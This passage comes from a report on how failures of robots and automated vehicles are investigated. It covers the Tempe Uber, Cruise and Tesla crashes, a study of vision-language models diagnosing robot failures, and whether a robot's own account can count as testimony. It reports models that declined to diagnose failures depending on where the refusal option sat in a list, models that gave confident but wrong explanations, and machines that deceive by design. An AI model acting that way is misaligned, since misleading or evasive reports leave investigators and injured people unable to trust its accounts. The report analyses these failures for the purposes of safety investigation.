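- In detection failures, the robot couldn't find the object because something hid it, it was missing, the instruction used a name the robot didn't know, or the light was too dim.
- In placement failures, the robot couldn't put the object into a container because the container was closed, too full or out of reach.

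They collected 2,200 failures of each kind and trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to identify the cause from the recorded data. If a classifier can do this reliably, the data must contain information about the cause. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better classifier might still find it.

A high score can still be misleading, so Pathak and Krishna accepted one only after three checks. For the shuffle check, they scrambled the labels giving the cause of each failure and retrained the classifier. Its score had to fall to chance, because otherwise the right answers were leaking into the data. For the transfer check, they tested the classifier on scenes with camera angles, table textures and lighting that it had not seen in training. The classifier failed if it lost more than a quarter of its advantage over chance. For the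 separation check, they required training and test examples to come from different simulator runs, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising near-copies.

| Failure and data | Score | Always guessing the most common cause | Score from unseen camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, force data | 0.986 | 0.347 | Not applicable |
| Grasp, images (best classifier) | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.506 |
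| Detection, images | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Placement, images | 0.998 | 0.397 | 0.605 |

A classifier using force data from sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper identified the cause of a grasp failure almost every time. To check that it wasn't just detecting how severe the faults were, Pathak and Krishna trained it on mild faults and tested it on severe ones, and then did the reverse. It scored at least 0.95 in both tests, and 0.97 when they compared only faults of similar size.

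Images were far less useful for grasp failures. A simple classifier using two images scored 0.442, and it did no better than chance on unseen camera angles. More advanced image classifiers levelled off at about 0.55, and a network trained on video from start to finish did not improve on that.

The classifier scored almost perfectly on placement failures when it used images, but the score was worthless. One of the faults moved the container, so the classifier had learned where in the picture the container usually was, and its score fell sharply when the camera moved. An analysis tool trained on accidents from a single warehouse could have the same flaw, and its owners might not notice until they used it somewhere else.

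Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that their comparison between cameras and force sensors partly reflects how they built the simulation. The simulator doesn't draw grip force, weight or friction, so the causes of grasp failures were invisible to the camera, while the causes of detection failures were mostly visible parts of the scene. A real camera might pick up a sagging arm or the look of a heavy object. The experiment did measure how much indirect evidence reached the camera through the object's movement, but the 0.55 could well be different on a real robot. Pathak and Krishna say they would first repeat the experiment on real hardware.

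Even the 0.986 score was achieved under favourable conditions. The classifier learned from many failures with known causes and had to choose among only three causes. Investigators of a real accident usually have one failure, and its cause may be one that nobody anticipated. A working script also controlled the arm throughout the study, so none of the failures began with a learned policy choosing a bad action. Force data may show that a cup was heavy, but the study does not establish that they would show why a policy squeezed it too hard.

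Still, the results suggest that designers of robot recorders should give more attention to force sensors. The 2022 draft has named fields for cameras, microphones and even line-following sensors, but none for force in the wrist. A manufacturer would have to put those readings in a field that the draft leaves free for manufacturers' own use. An object can also slip in much less than two seconds, so recording at the default rate might miss the slip. In a home, force readings have the further advantage of disclosing much less about the residents than video does.

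### Vision-language models as failure analysts

Even if the data contain the cause, somebody has to find it. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on failures from the same simulations. The models normally received eight images, the instruction given to the robot and a statement that the attempt had failed. They had to choose the cause from a list, which in the main version included "cannot be determined".

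None of the models did well with images alone. For grasp failures, the best model scored 0.343 on the test set, while always naming the most common cause would have scored 0.400. The images of detection failures were more informative, but no model scored above 0.2 when it was free to decline. Without the option to decline, two models scored 0.389 and 0.417, against 0.306 for always naming the most common cause. Pathak and Krishna write that no model ever beat this baseline from images, but by their own figures these two did. The margin was only three or four of the 36 test cases, though, and both models scored far below the classifier's 0.910.

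Three of the models seemed cautious when "cannot be determined" was the last option on the list, because they mostly chose it. When Pathak and Krishna moved that option to the top, one model, Qwen2.5-VL, went from choosing it for every grasp failure to choosing it for 3 to 6 per cent of them. In 33 of 35 cases, it now chose whichever option was second. For detection failures, the same change reduced how often another model, Cosmos-Reason2, chose "cannot be determined" from 94 per cent to 3 per cent.

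Cosmos-Reason2 kept refusing to diagnose grasp failures wherever the refusal option appeared in the list. With that option first, it declined when the images held little information and answered when they held more. But it refused nearly everything when the option was last, and its answers on detection failures were no better than the baseline. An investigator who tested it only with the refusal option first could easily have credited it with good judgement.

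The models' stated confidence was no help either. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause.

Pathak and Krishna also asked two of the models to explain detection failures in free text. Pixtral's explanations were correct in 8 per cent of cases and Cosmos3-Nano's in none. When something hid most of the object, Pixtral attributed the failure to the gripper's position, and neither model ever mentioned the lighting in a dim scene. These explanations sound like a robot technician's, so a reader who doesn't know the true cause could well believe them. When Pathak and Krishna instead described the relevant fact in one sentence, both models picked the right cause in at least 90 per cent of cases. They could apparently reason from the fact, but they failed to find it in the images.

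For grasp failures, a ten-line text summary of the force data helped the models more than the images had. With the text alone, four of the six models now beat the baseline of 0.400, scoring between 0.457 and 0.543. Qwen2.5-VL needed the images as well to beat it, and Cosmos-Reason2 did not improve. The gains are modest, since a score of 0.457 means 16 correct answers out of 35 and the baseline is 14. Llama 3.2 had the best score with the text alone but lost its entire advantage when it also received the images.

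All six are fairly small open models, and Pathak and Krishna did not test the most capable systems of 2026, which might do better. An investigator who wants to use a model could first test it in the same way, on failures with known causes and with the answer options in several different orders.

Pathak and Krishna were mainly interested in when a robot should ask a person what went wrong. They set the cost of a correct repair at 1, the total cost of a wrong repair followed by a correct one at 11, and the cost of a question at 3. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, acting on it costs 11 − 10p on average. The simulated person gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, an unhelpful one 15 per cent and a wrong one 5 per cent, so asking and then repairing costs 6 − 1.5p on average. The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 0.59. The models' accuracy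 on grasp failures was around 0.3, so they should have asked every time when a question cost 3, and never when it cost 10. None of them adjusted properly to the cost of a question. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time even at 10, while Llama 3.2 asked in fewer than a third of cases even at 1.

Asking a person helped the four models for which Pathak and Krishna report results. They chose the right cause in 70 to 81 per cent of the cases in which they asked, which is close to the reliability of the person answering. But that person had used almost the same words as the list of causes the models chose from. When the replies described what a bystander might have noticed, such as the object sliding out of the robot's fingers, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 78.8 to 53.8 per cent and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77.1 to 48.0 per cent. The accuracy of the other two changed little. One model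 took "it skidded out" to mean that the object had never been there. Real witnesses talk much more like the bystander, so a model that reads their statements alongside a log may misunderstand the evidence that the sensors didn't record.

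## Who holds the evidence after a crash

The investigators in the exoskeleton exercise could read the log because the organisers wanted them to have it. After a real crash, the company that built or operated the machine usually holds the fullest record, and it can share all, part or none of it. Three American road crashes led to very different inquiries, largely because the companies handled their data differently.

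### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took up the case. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline of how the software classified Herzberg:

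| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
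| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that type of object. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to follow the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, but the software never predicted that path. Its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

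The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for harder or more abrupt braking than its limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, without warning the operator. Uber told the investigators it had added this delay because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the car still could not avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. So 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

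The NTSB could explain this much because Uber cooperated. The company supplied data from the whole trip and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the software consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of the Uber division that had built it, and a director from Volvo. An outsider with only the log could have seen the classification changing, but would have needed design documents or a helpful engineer to learn that each change erased the object's history, or why the car waited a second before acting.

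A company that helps investigate its own product has an interest in what the investigation finds. The investigators compared Uber's figures for the car's movements with data from Volvo's standard recording modules, and the two sets agreed. But Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigators had to rely on Uber for that. Uber's records of those classifications are so unflattering to the company that it seems unlikely anybody there made them up.

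The companies also ran the counterfactual tests. Uber fed the sensor data from the crash into a version of its software from September 2018 and reported that this version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. It kept an object's past positions and no longer delayed braking, but it also contained other changes, so the test can't show which change would have been enough. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which had been inactive because Uber's system disabled it when driving. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulated versions of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This simulation isolates one factor, but Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

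Records also contradicted the operator, who told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's data show no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and a camera in the car recorded her looking down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors.

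The timeline lists the labels but not what in the laser measurements produced them, so it doesn't show why the classification kept changing. The investigators could manage without this because people at Uber had decided what the software would do with each label, and could explain those decisions. Keeping an object's past positions should help no matter why a label was wrong.

### The causes outside Uber's log

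Carl Macrae, one of the two investigators in the exoskeleton exercise, had earlier studied the Uber crash. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 reports, including NTSB files, Uber's own documents and in-depth news stories. He sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. Much of what he describes happened months before the crash and in offices, so the car could not have logged it:

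- Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one in October 2017.
- It had disbanded a team of specialist operators who tested the cars in difficult situations.
- New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests.
- Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its tests, and operators who noticed a safety problem could not halt them.

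Some of Macrae's other points, such as the pressure on operators to drive as many miles as possible, come from press reports and are less well supported than the one-second delay. The NTSB found in Uber's own records that, between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who watched video from inside the cars identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It therefore knew that operators used their phones, but it still checked the videos infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation.

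These organisational causes are difficult to test. A second operator might not have prevented the crash, because that person's job had been to follow the car's path on a laptop and annotate unusual events, so they might have been looking at a screen too. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have discouraged the operator from streaming television, and neither company could simulate that effect.

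### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was severely injured.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what the company had told regulators. In January, Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a redacted version of Exponent's. In its summary, Cruise says that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the software failed to recognise that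 the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports and arrived at an account less favorable to Cruise. Cruise says the taxi "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian, but by Exponent's figures she entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead, and the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking at once. Instead, it sped up slightly and issued its braking command about half a second later. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout the event, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them.

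Koopman could find all this even though the public version of Exponent's report has some odd omissions. For instance, it gives the pedestrian's speed when the Nissan hit her but not her direction. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, the technical side of the crash is fairly well explained. That explanation took almost four months to become public, and on the day after the crash some officials did not even know that the taxi had moved again after it stopped.

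Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. The video was ready at 2.14 a.m., although employees received no notice of it until 6.28. By then, an engineer had worked out from other data that the taxi had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath, and had told colleagues so at 3.45. More than 100 employees had this information before the company's meetings with officials that day. Other people got much less:

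| Recipient | What Cruise gave them |
|---|---|
| Police at the scene | A 14-second video without the dragging |
| Journalists | A slowed-down video that ended around the moment of impact, and a statement that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video on 3 October, with a discussion of the dragging |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | The full video, with interruptions, in a meeting on 3 October, and a copy within hours; no mention of the dragging in the meeting or in written reports on 3 and 11 October |
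| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: Cruise employees say they played the full video on 3 October, while the DMV says it did not see the dragging |

The police let Cruise remove the taxi instead of impounding it, in exchange for the short video. Cruise therefore kept both the vehicle and the complete log.

Cruise's filing also shows that before the meeting, an NHTSA official had asked how the taxi moved after the impact and whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's team had prepared an answer about the dragging, which a company lawyer considered the biggest issue, according to one employee's notes. But the team planned to play the video and wait for questions. The video kept freezing because the presenter had a poor internet connection at home, and nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging.

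Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. This may be right, but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Cruise's statements to journalists are harder to excuse, because its communications team kept using the "complete stop" statement into the afternoon of 3 October, after senior members of the team knew it was false.

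The investigators also could not interview two of Cruise's remote assistants, who had described the crash to a colleague in October. One had seen the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and the other had seen the taxi already pulling over. Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its employees in December, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), and Quinn Emanuel learned about the two assistants only after that. One declined an interview and the other never replied.

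The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The third case reached the public through a lawsuit, rather than through a safety investigation like Tempe's or company-commissioned reviews like Cruise's. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It crashed into an SUV on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

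Uber had given its data to the investigators and helped them understand it. In the Tesla case, the two sides fought over the car's crash data and its recovery. Even when the NTSB has investigated a crash, US law bars plaintiffs from using any part of its report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The rule helps keep prevention separate from blame, but it also means that injured people may have to obtain and interpret the evidence a second time, against a company that has strong reasons to resist.

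In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The jury's 33 per cent is a judgement about responsibility, and engineers can't use it to explain the crash. McGee's search for his phone and a weakness in Autopilot could both pass the counterfactual test, but the test can't divide a crash between two necessary causes. A jury also doesn't have to identify which part of the software should have behaved differently, or recommend a change to it, as the NTSB would.

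Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In a new trial, another jury would have to assess the evidence more than seven years after the crash.

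### Access and readability

Of the four kinds of opacity, withheld data did the most damage in the Cruise case, even if Cruise withheld it more through carelessness than by design. Uber's and Cruise's cars both kept detailed logs, so a difference in recording can't explain why the NTSB learned so much about Uber's crash while the DMV disputed having seen the most important part of Cruise's. A difference in how readable the software was can't explain it either. The DMV could have learned about the dragging without understanding a neural network if somebody at Cruise had pointed it out or if the DMV had had a working copy of the video.

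In these three crashes, access and cooperation therefore mattered at least as much as how readable the software was. But the sample is small and unrepresentative. Each crash led to a federal investigation, an expensive internal review or a major lawsuit, and crashes that led to none of these may have left much less evidence.

The software in Tempe and San Francisco also produced intermediate results, such as a label, a predicted path or a type of collision, before it chose a movement, so the investigators could identify which of these was wrong. A vision-language-action model that goes directly from images to movements need not produce intermediate results like "bicycle, standing still", so even a developer as cooperative as Uber might be unable to explain why a robot failed to stop. If such robots become common, readability will matter more than it did in Tempe.

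### Two kicking humanoids

Access to evidence is still the more immediate problem with the humanoid robots filmed misbehaving in 2026. In September, a video circulated of an engineer in a Shaoxing laboratory testing a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. HuffPost Greece reports that the robot suddenly began a series of spinning kicks, some very close to the engineer's face, and that he backed away in time. The article says one kick sent his phone flying several metres, while a social media post embedded in it says the robot kicked a remote from his hand. Neither gives a cause.

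If the engineer was holding a remote rather than a phone, investigators would want to know which command he had just sent. The robot had apparently just started a movement test, so the kicks may have been a planned routine that he was standing too close to. He may have pressed the wrong button, or the robot may have received the right command and done something else. The video could look the same in all three cases. A log of the commands the robot received, together with the test plan, would probably be enough to tell them apart. Investigators would have to interpret a neural network only if the command turned out to be right.

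In an incident reported in February, a Unitree G1 robot lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. According to the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, it fell, began to thrash, and kicked a man in the nose when he tried to hold it. The only explanation came from Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robotics company, Booster Robotics. He blamed reinforcement learning, a training method in which a robot learns by trial and error which movements earn a reward. He thinks this teaches robots to do anything they can to get up after a fall.

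Chen's explanation is plausible, and it fits other videos in which fallen G1s fling their arms and legs. But it describes how robots with this kind of training tend to behave, and he doesn't seem to have had any data from this robot. To check it, an investigator would need to know whether the robot was running a policy for getting up when its foot hit the man. They could then run that policy in a simulator, with and without a person in the way, and see whether it ever restrained the robot's movements. Both steps require the robot's log and the exact version of its software, so an outsider would need Unitree's help.

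## Why a robot cannot take part in failure analysis as a person can

An investigator of the kicks in Shaoxing could ask the engineer which command he thought he had sent, whether the robot had done anything odd that morning, and why he was standing so close. The robot could provide a log at best. Some robots can also produce spoken explanations, but these are a poor substitute for an interview.

Safety investigators depend heavily on what people are willing to tell them. The English National Health Service receives reports of more than 2 million safety incidents a year, according to Winfield and colleagues, and only about 50,000 involve moderate harm or worse. Hospitals would probably never have known about many of the others if staff had not reported them. Investigators also use techniques to help witnesses remember. In cognitive interviewing, for example, the witness pictures the scene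 again, mentions every detail, however trivial, and may go through the events in a different order.

### If a nurse had pushed the cart

Suppose a nurse, instead of a robot, had pushed the hospital's delivery cart into the patient. She tells the investigators that an alarm had gone off and she was looking towards it. She thought the corridor was empty because the patients were supposed to be in bed. When asked whether she had used that cart before, she remembers that it pulls to the left. She says she was walking slowly, then corrects herself when the investigators show her the corridor video. She promises to stop at that corner in future.

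A robot's sensors usually record more than the nurse could remember, but she can report what caught her attention. The rule-based cart's log might contain a scanner reading of an object 80 centimetres away, and engineers can look up what the program does with such a reading. They can't look up what the learned cart does with its saved picture of the corridor. If the learned cart could also talk, it might mention the patient when describing the picture. This would show that its language model can find a patient in a picture, but not that the patient affected the steering.

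The nurse's false belief that the corridor was empty may be the most useful thing she reports, because the hospital can find out why she held it. Stored values in rule-based software can be useful in a similar way, as the value "bicycle, standing still" in Uber's software was after the Tempe crash. A learned policy may have no such value that anybody can find. A talking cart can generate the sentence "I thought the corridor was clear", but researchers need experiments to check whether such sentences match the computation behind the action.

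Nobody had planned to ask about a cart that pulls to the left. In Rose's case, the cleaner listed her whole weekly routine, which included the disinfectant. A recorder stores only what somebody chose in advance. Engineers can partly make up for this by reading a rule-based program to see what it would do in a situation the log doesn't cover, but they have to run a learned policy to find out. A talking cart can produce an answer to any question, even if its data don't contain one, and the answer may be as unreliable as the free-text explanations in Pathak and Krishna's experiment.

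The nurse's claim about her speed was useful even though it was false, because the investigators could show her the video and ask again. A log can also conflict with other evidence, but investigators can't question it to get a correction. A talking cart would probably give a new answer if an investigator told it that the old one was wrong, but it might do so even if the old one had been right.

The nurse can promise to change only her own habits. If the cart is rule-based, its engineers can do more, because they can change one rule and install it on every cart in the hospital that evening. If the cart uses a learned policy, they can retrain it, with less certainty about the result. If a talking cart produces the sentence "I will be more careful", nothing changes unless its developers have built a memory that feeds the sentence into later decisions, so only they can keep that promise, whether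 or not a machine could owe one to anyone.

The nurse could also have reported the faulty cart a week earlier, before it hit anybody, if she wasn't afraid of getting into trouble. A robot has no job to lose and could send a report after every emergency stop, but it can report only the kinds of events that somebody has defined. The company that receives the reports may still keep quiet about them because it is afraid of getting into trouble.

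### Records, accounts and testimony

A record is data the robot stored during the event, such as a wheel speed with a time stamp. A generated account is text that a model produces, usually afterwards, from records or other inputs. Testimony is a statement by someone who was there, vouches for it and can be questioned about it. A faulty sensor can make a record wrong, and a model can produce a wrong account even from correct records.

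In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that says it slowed down to avoid hitting a pedestrian who "suddenly stepped onto the crosswalk". Records could confirm that the robot slowed down and where the pedestrian was at each moment, but they don't contain the robot's reason or the word "suddenly". That word puts some of the blame on the pedestrian, which would help a manufacturer facing a lawsuit.

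Salvini and colleagues write that a robot cannot testify in court because the law does not recognise it as a person. A court might still accept its account as evidence, treating it as another way of presenting the stored data. They also write that all evidence is admissible and the judge only has to decide whether it is reliable, but American courts, at least, exclude much hearsay and can exclude expert methods they find unreliable.

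The main worry is that courts will trust robots' explanations too readily. Judges know that human witnesses lie and forget, but a judge who doesn't understand how a robot produces its explanations may assume that they are true and complete. Studies of pilots and of doctors who use decision-support software have found people relying too much on automated advice. UK common law also presumes that a computer was working properly when it produced its data. Anyone who wants to rebut this presumption needs an expert, whom a defendant may not be able to afford, and the best experts on a particular robot may work for its manufacturer.

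Salvini and colleagues also point out that developers add these explanations to make robots easier to trust and get along with, not for use in court. An explanation that reassures a customer may leave out what an investigator needs. Salvini and colleagues advise against relying on a robot's account alone and want investigators to be able to extract the raw data as well.

### The Molly problem

Salvini and colleagues still see a need for robots that can give evidence, because there may be no other witness to an accident. They cite the Molly problem, a thought experiment used in a public survey by a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. A girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* asks what should happen next. The group's chair, Bryn Balcombe,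 says in Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars* that the problem was meant to make people think about how much an AI driver must be able to explain.

Balcombe (2022) presented the results, which include these:

| What respondents expected | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the car's speed at impact | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Recall of whether the software detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
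| Recall of whether it detected her as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Recall of what it did to avoid or reduce the harm | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Similar recall for near misses | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| A ban on driving for software without recall | 73% | 15% | 12% |

The 73 per cent isn't a reliable estimate of what the public thinks, because anyone could take the survey online, ITU calls the results preliminary, and Balcombe's slides don't give the number of respondents.

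Respondents wanted to know times, speeds, and what the car detected and did, all of which a good recorder could store. None of the questions that Balcombe reports is about why the car acted as it did. Salvini and colleagues take the survey as support for systems that can store, recall and explain what they did, but it supports only the first two, because someone who wants to ban cars without a recorder may not want cars to explain themselves.

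A learned policy that assigns no labels to what it detects would have no record of whether it had detected Molly as a human. Its developers could add a separate program that labels people, but the log would contain that program's labels, which may not have influenced the steering.

People may also assume that cars can already do these things. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) describes a study in which most participants believed that automated vehicles would stop after an accident, call the police and record the scene. Vehicles at the time could not fully do this, and the rules might not require it. A 1968 road traffic convention does require human drivers to stop and, if others involved in the accident ask, to identify themselves.

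### Roth's tests for machine statements

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, looks for ways to test what machines report. Jurors can examine a bloodstained knife themselves, but if they only hear about it from a witness, they need to know whether to believe the witness. Roth argues that many machine outputs are more like the witness's account than the knife. In 2015, a US appeals court allowed prosecutors to use a Google Earth pin as evidence that officers had arrested a man north of the Mexican border, though it conceded that the pin would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand.

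Some courts and scholars treat a machine's output as a statement by its programmer. Roth rejects this because the programmer did not observe the event. Investigators who interview a robot's developers can therefore learn how the robot works, but not what happened in the corridor. She identifies three ways in which a machine's output can mislead:

- It can be false by design. Volkswagen's software reported misleading emissions during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to deceive, as robots in one experiment did when they learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to food.
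- It can be unclear or misleading in context. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct gives an accurate reading of the wrong air.
- It can rest on a faulty analysis. After a fatal crash, Tesla suspected that the car's radar had detected a truck trailer but discounted it, because the design ignored certain structures to prevent false braking.

Roth adapts her remedies from the ways courts test human witnesses. A party could challenge a machine's output with its earlier, inconsistent outputs. Courts could require a second machine to confirm the first, which would have ended one New York prosecution before trial because two DNA programs gave conflicting results about the defendant. They could also let lawyers question machines that can answer. Roth sees no point in putting such a machine under oath or making it face the accused, unless someone has programmed it to show physical signs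 of nervousness, such as sweating.

Some of these remedies would work less well on a talking robot. A witness who changes her story may be lying or have forgotten something, but a robot's answers may differ only because language models often choose their words partly at random. Asking the same question a hundred times would show how stable the answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong. A second copy of the same model would provide little corroboration, since it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

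Experts can also examine the software. One expert reviewed the code of a breath-alcohol machine in New Jersey and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The courts accepted the machine's results, but the state's supreme court ordered changes to the program. No expert could review a learned policy in this way, so investigators have to rely more on varying its inputs.

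Roth wrote before talking robots were a practical concern, and her proposals are for trials, which have different aims from safety investigations. Welton (2024) has since argued against judges who consider it impossible or impractical to confront a machine. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth also worries that people may trust algorithmic tools too much, overlooking errors and bias because they seem objective.

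### Human witnesses and their reasons

The nurse's account of her own actions may be less reliable than the comparison suggests. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they did something. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation give whatever cause seems plausible to them, without having observed the real one.

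The nurse may sincerely believe that the alarm distracted her when she was in fact too tired to notice anyone, even without it. This is very close to the complaint about robots' generated accounts.

Investigators can question the nurse further and hold her to her answers, but cross-examination works best on people who are lying, vague or inconsistent. The shoppers were sincere, and would presumably have denied the effect under oath too. Roth observes that cross-examination doesn't seem to have helped in any of the wrongful convictions that involved junk science. Safety investigators also deliberately give up some of their power to press witnesses when they promise staff that managers won't use their statements against them.

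Further questions are more useful for finding out what the nurse saw and intended. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they were attending to, what they felt and what they planned, but doubted their knowledge of causes. The investigators can ask the nurse which alarm she heard and where it came from, then check whether it sounded at that time. Her explanation of why she missed the patient will remain about as doubtful as before. Winfield and colleagues advise investigators to look for forensic evidence before they accept a causal claim from a witness.

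So the reply works for only part of what a witness contributes, though probably the more useful part. People can't reliably give their true reasons, so it would be unfair to dismiss a robot's account just because it may not give the true reasons either. The better objection is that the account may not be a first-hand report of what the robot detected and what it was doing. Unlike the nurse, who pushed the cart and answers the questions about it, the language model that answers for a robot may have had no part in steering it.

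### Replay in place of questions

In one respect, a robot is a much better subject for an investigation than a person. Investigators can copy its software and rerun the same few seconds with it, changing one thing at a time. They can't send the nurse back down the corridor without the alarm, because she now knows a patient was in the way. A copy of the cart's policy from before the accident has no trace of the collision. The investigators could move the patient, change the gown or brighten the lights, and run each version a hundred times.

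For the counterfactual test in why-because analysis, running a machine on different inputs is better than interviewing a person. A nurse who is asked whether she would have stopped for a patient in a white gown can only guess. Roth compares running a machine on different inputs to asking an expert witness hypothetical questions, and suggests that it may be as important as access to the source code.

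It also requires a lot, even when investigators have the exact software, the recorded inputs and a good simulator:

- They need the right to run the software themselves. Uber ran the test of its own newer software after the Tempe crash and reported the result. The maker of one of the DNA programs that Roth discusses gives defendants access only for a limited time.
- They need the results of every run. A manufacturer could run fifty replays and hand over the three that make its robot look best. Roth would treat these like photographs of an accident scene, where a party that shows the court its best picture should have to disclose the others.
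- They need to know what the policy had in memory. Some policies carry information forward from earlier moments, and a replay that starts ten seconds before the impact may leave it out.
- The changes have to be realistic. If somebody recolours a gown in a saved image, the edges may look like nothing a real camera would produce, and the policy may respond to the edges.

Investigators also need to know what to change in a replay. Ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, which a computer could work through in a reasonable time, but the colour of the gown won't be among the ten unless somebody thinks of it. The nurse mentioned the cart's pull to the left because a question reminded her of it. A replay shows only the effects of the changes investigators make, so they will still have to get many of their ideas from the people who work on the ward.

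### "The robot seemed shy"

The way people describe robots also makes failures harder to investigate. In interviews for a research project on robot accidents, investigators told Salvini and colleagues that people tend to compare social robots to living things, and might say that a robot was shy or behaving oddly. Witnesses seldom talk about other machines this way. It would be surprising to hear a flight crew call the flight control system "a bit aggressive". These findings are preliminary, but they seem plausible given how people treat robot vacuum cleaners.

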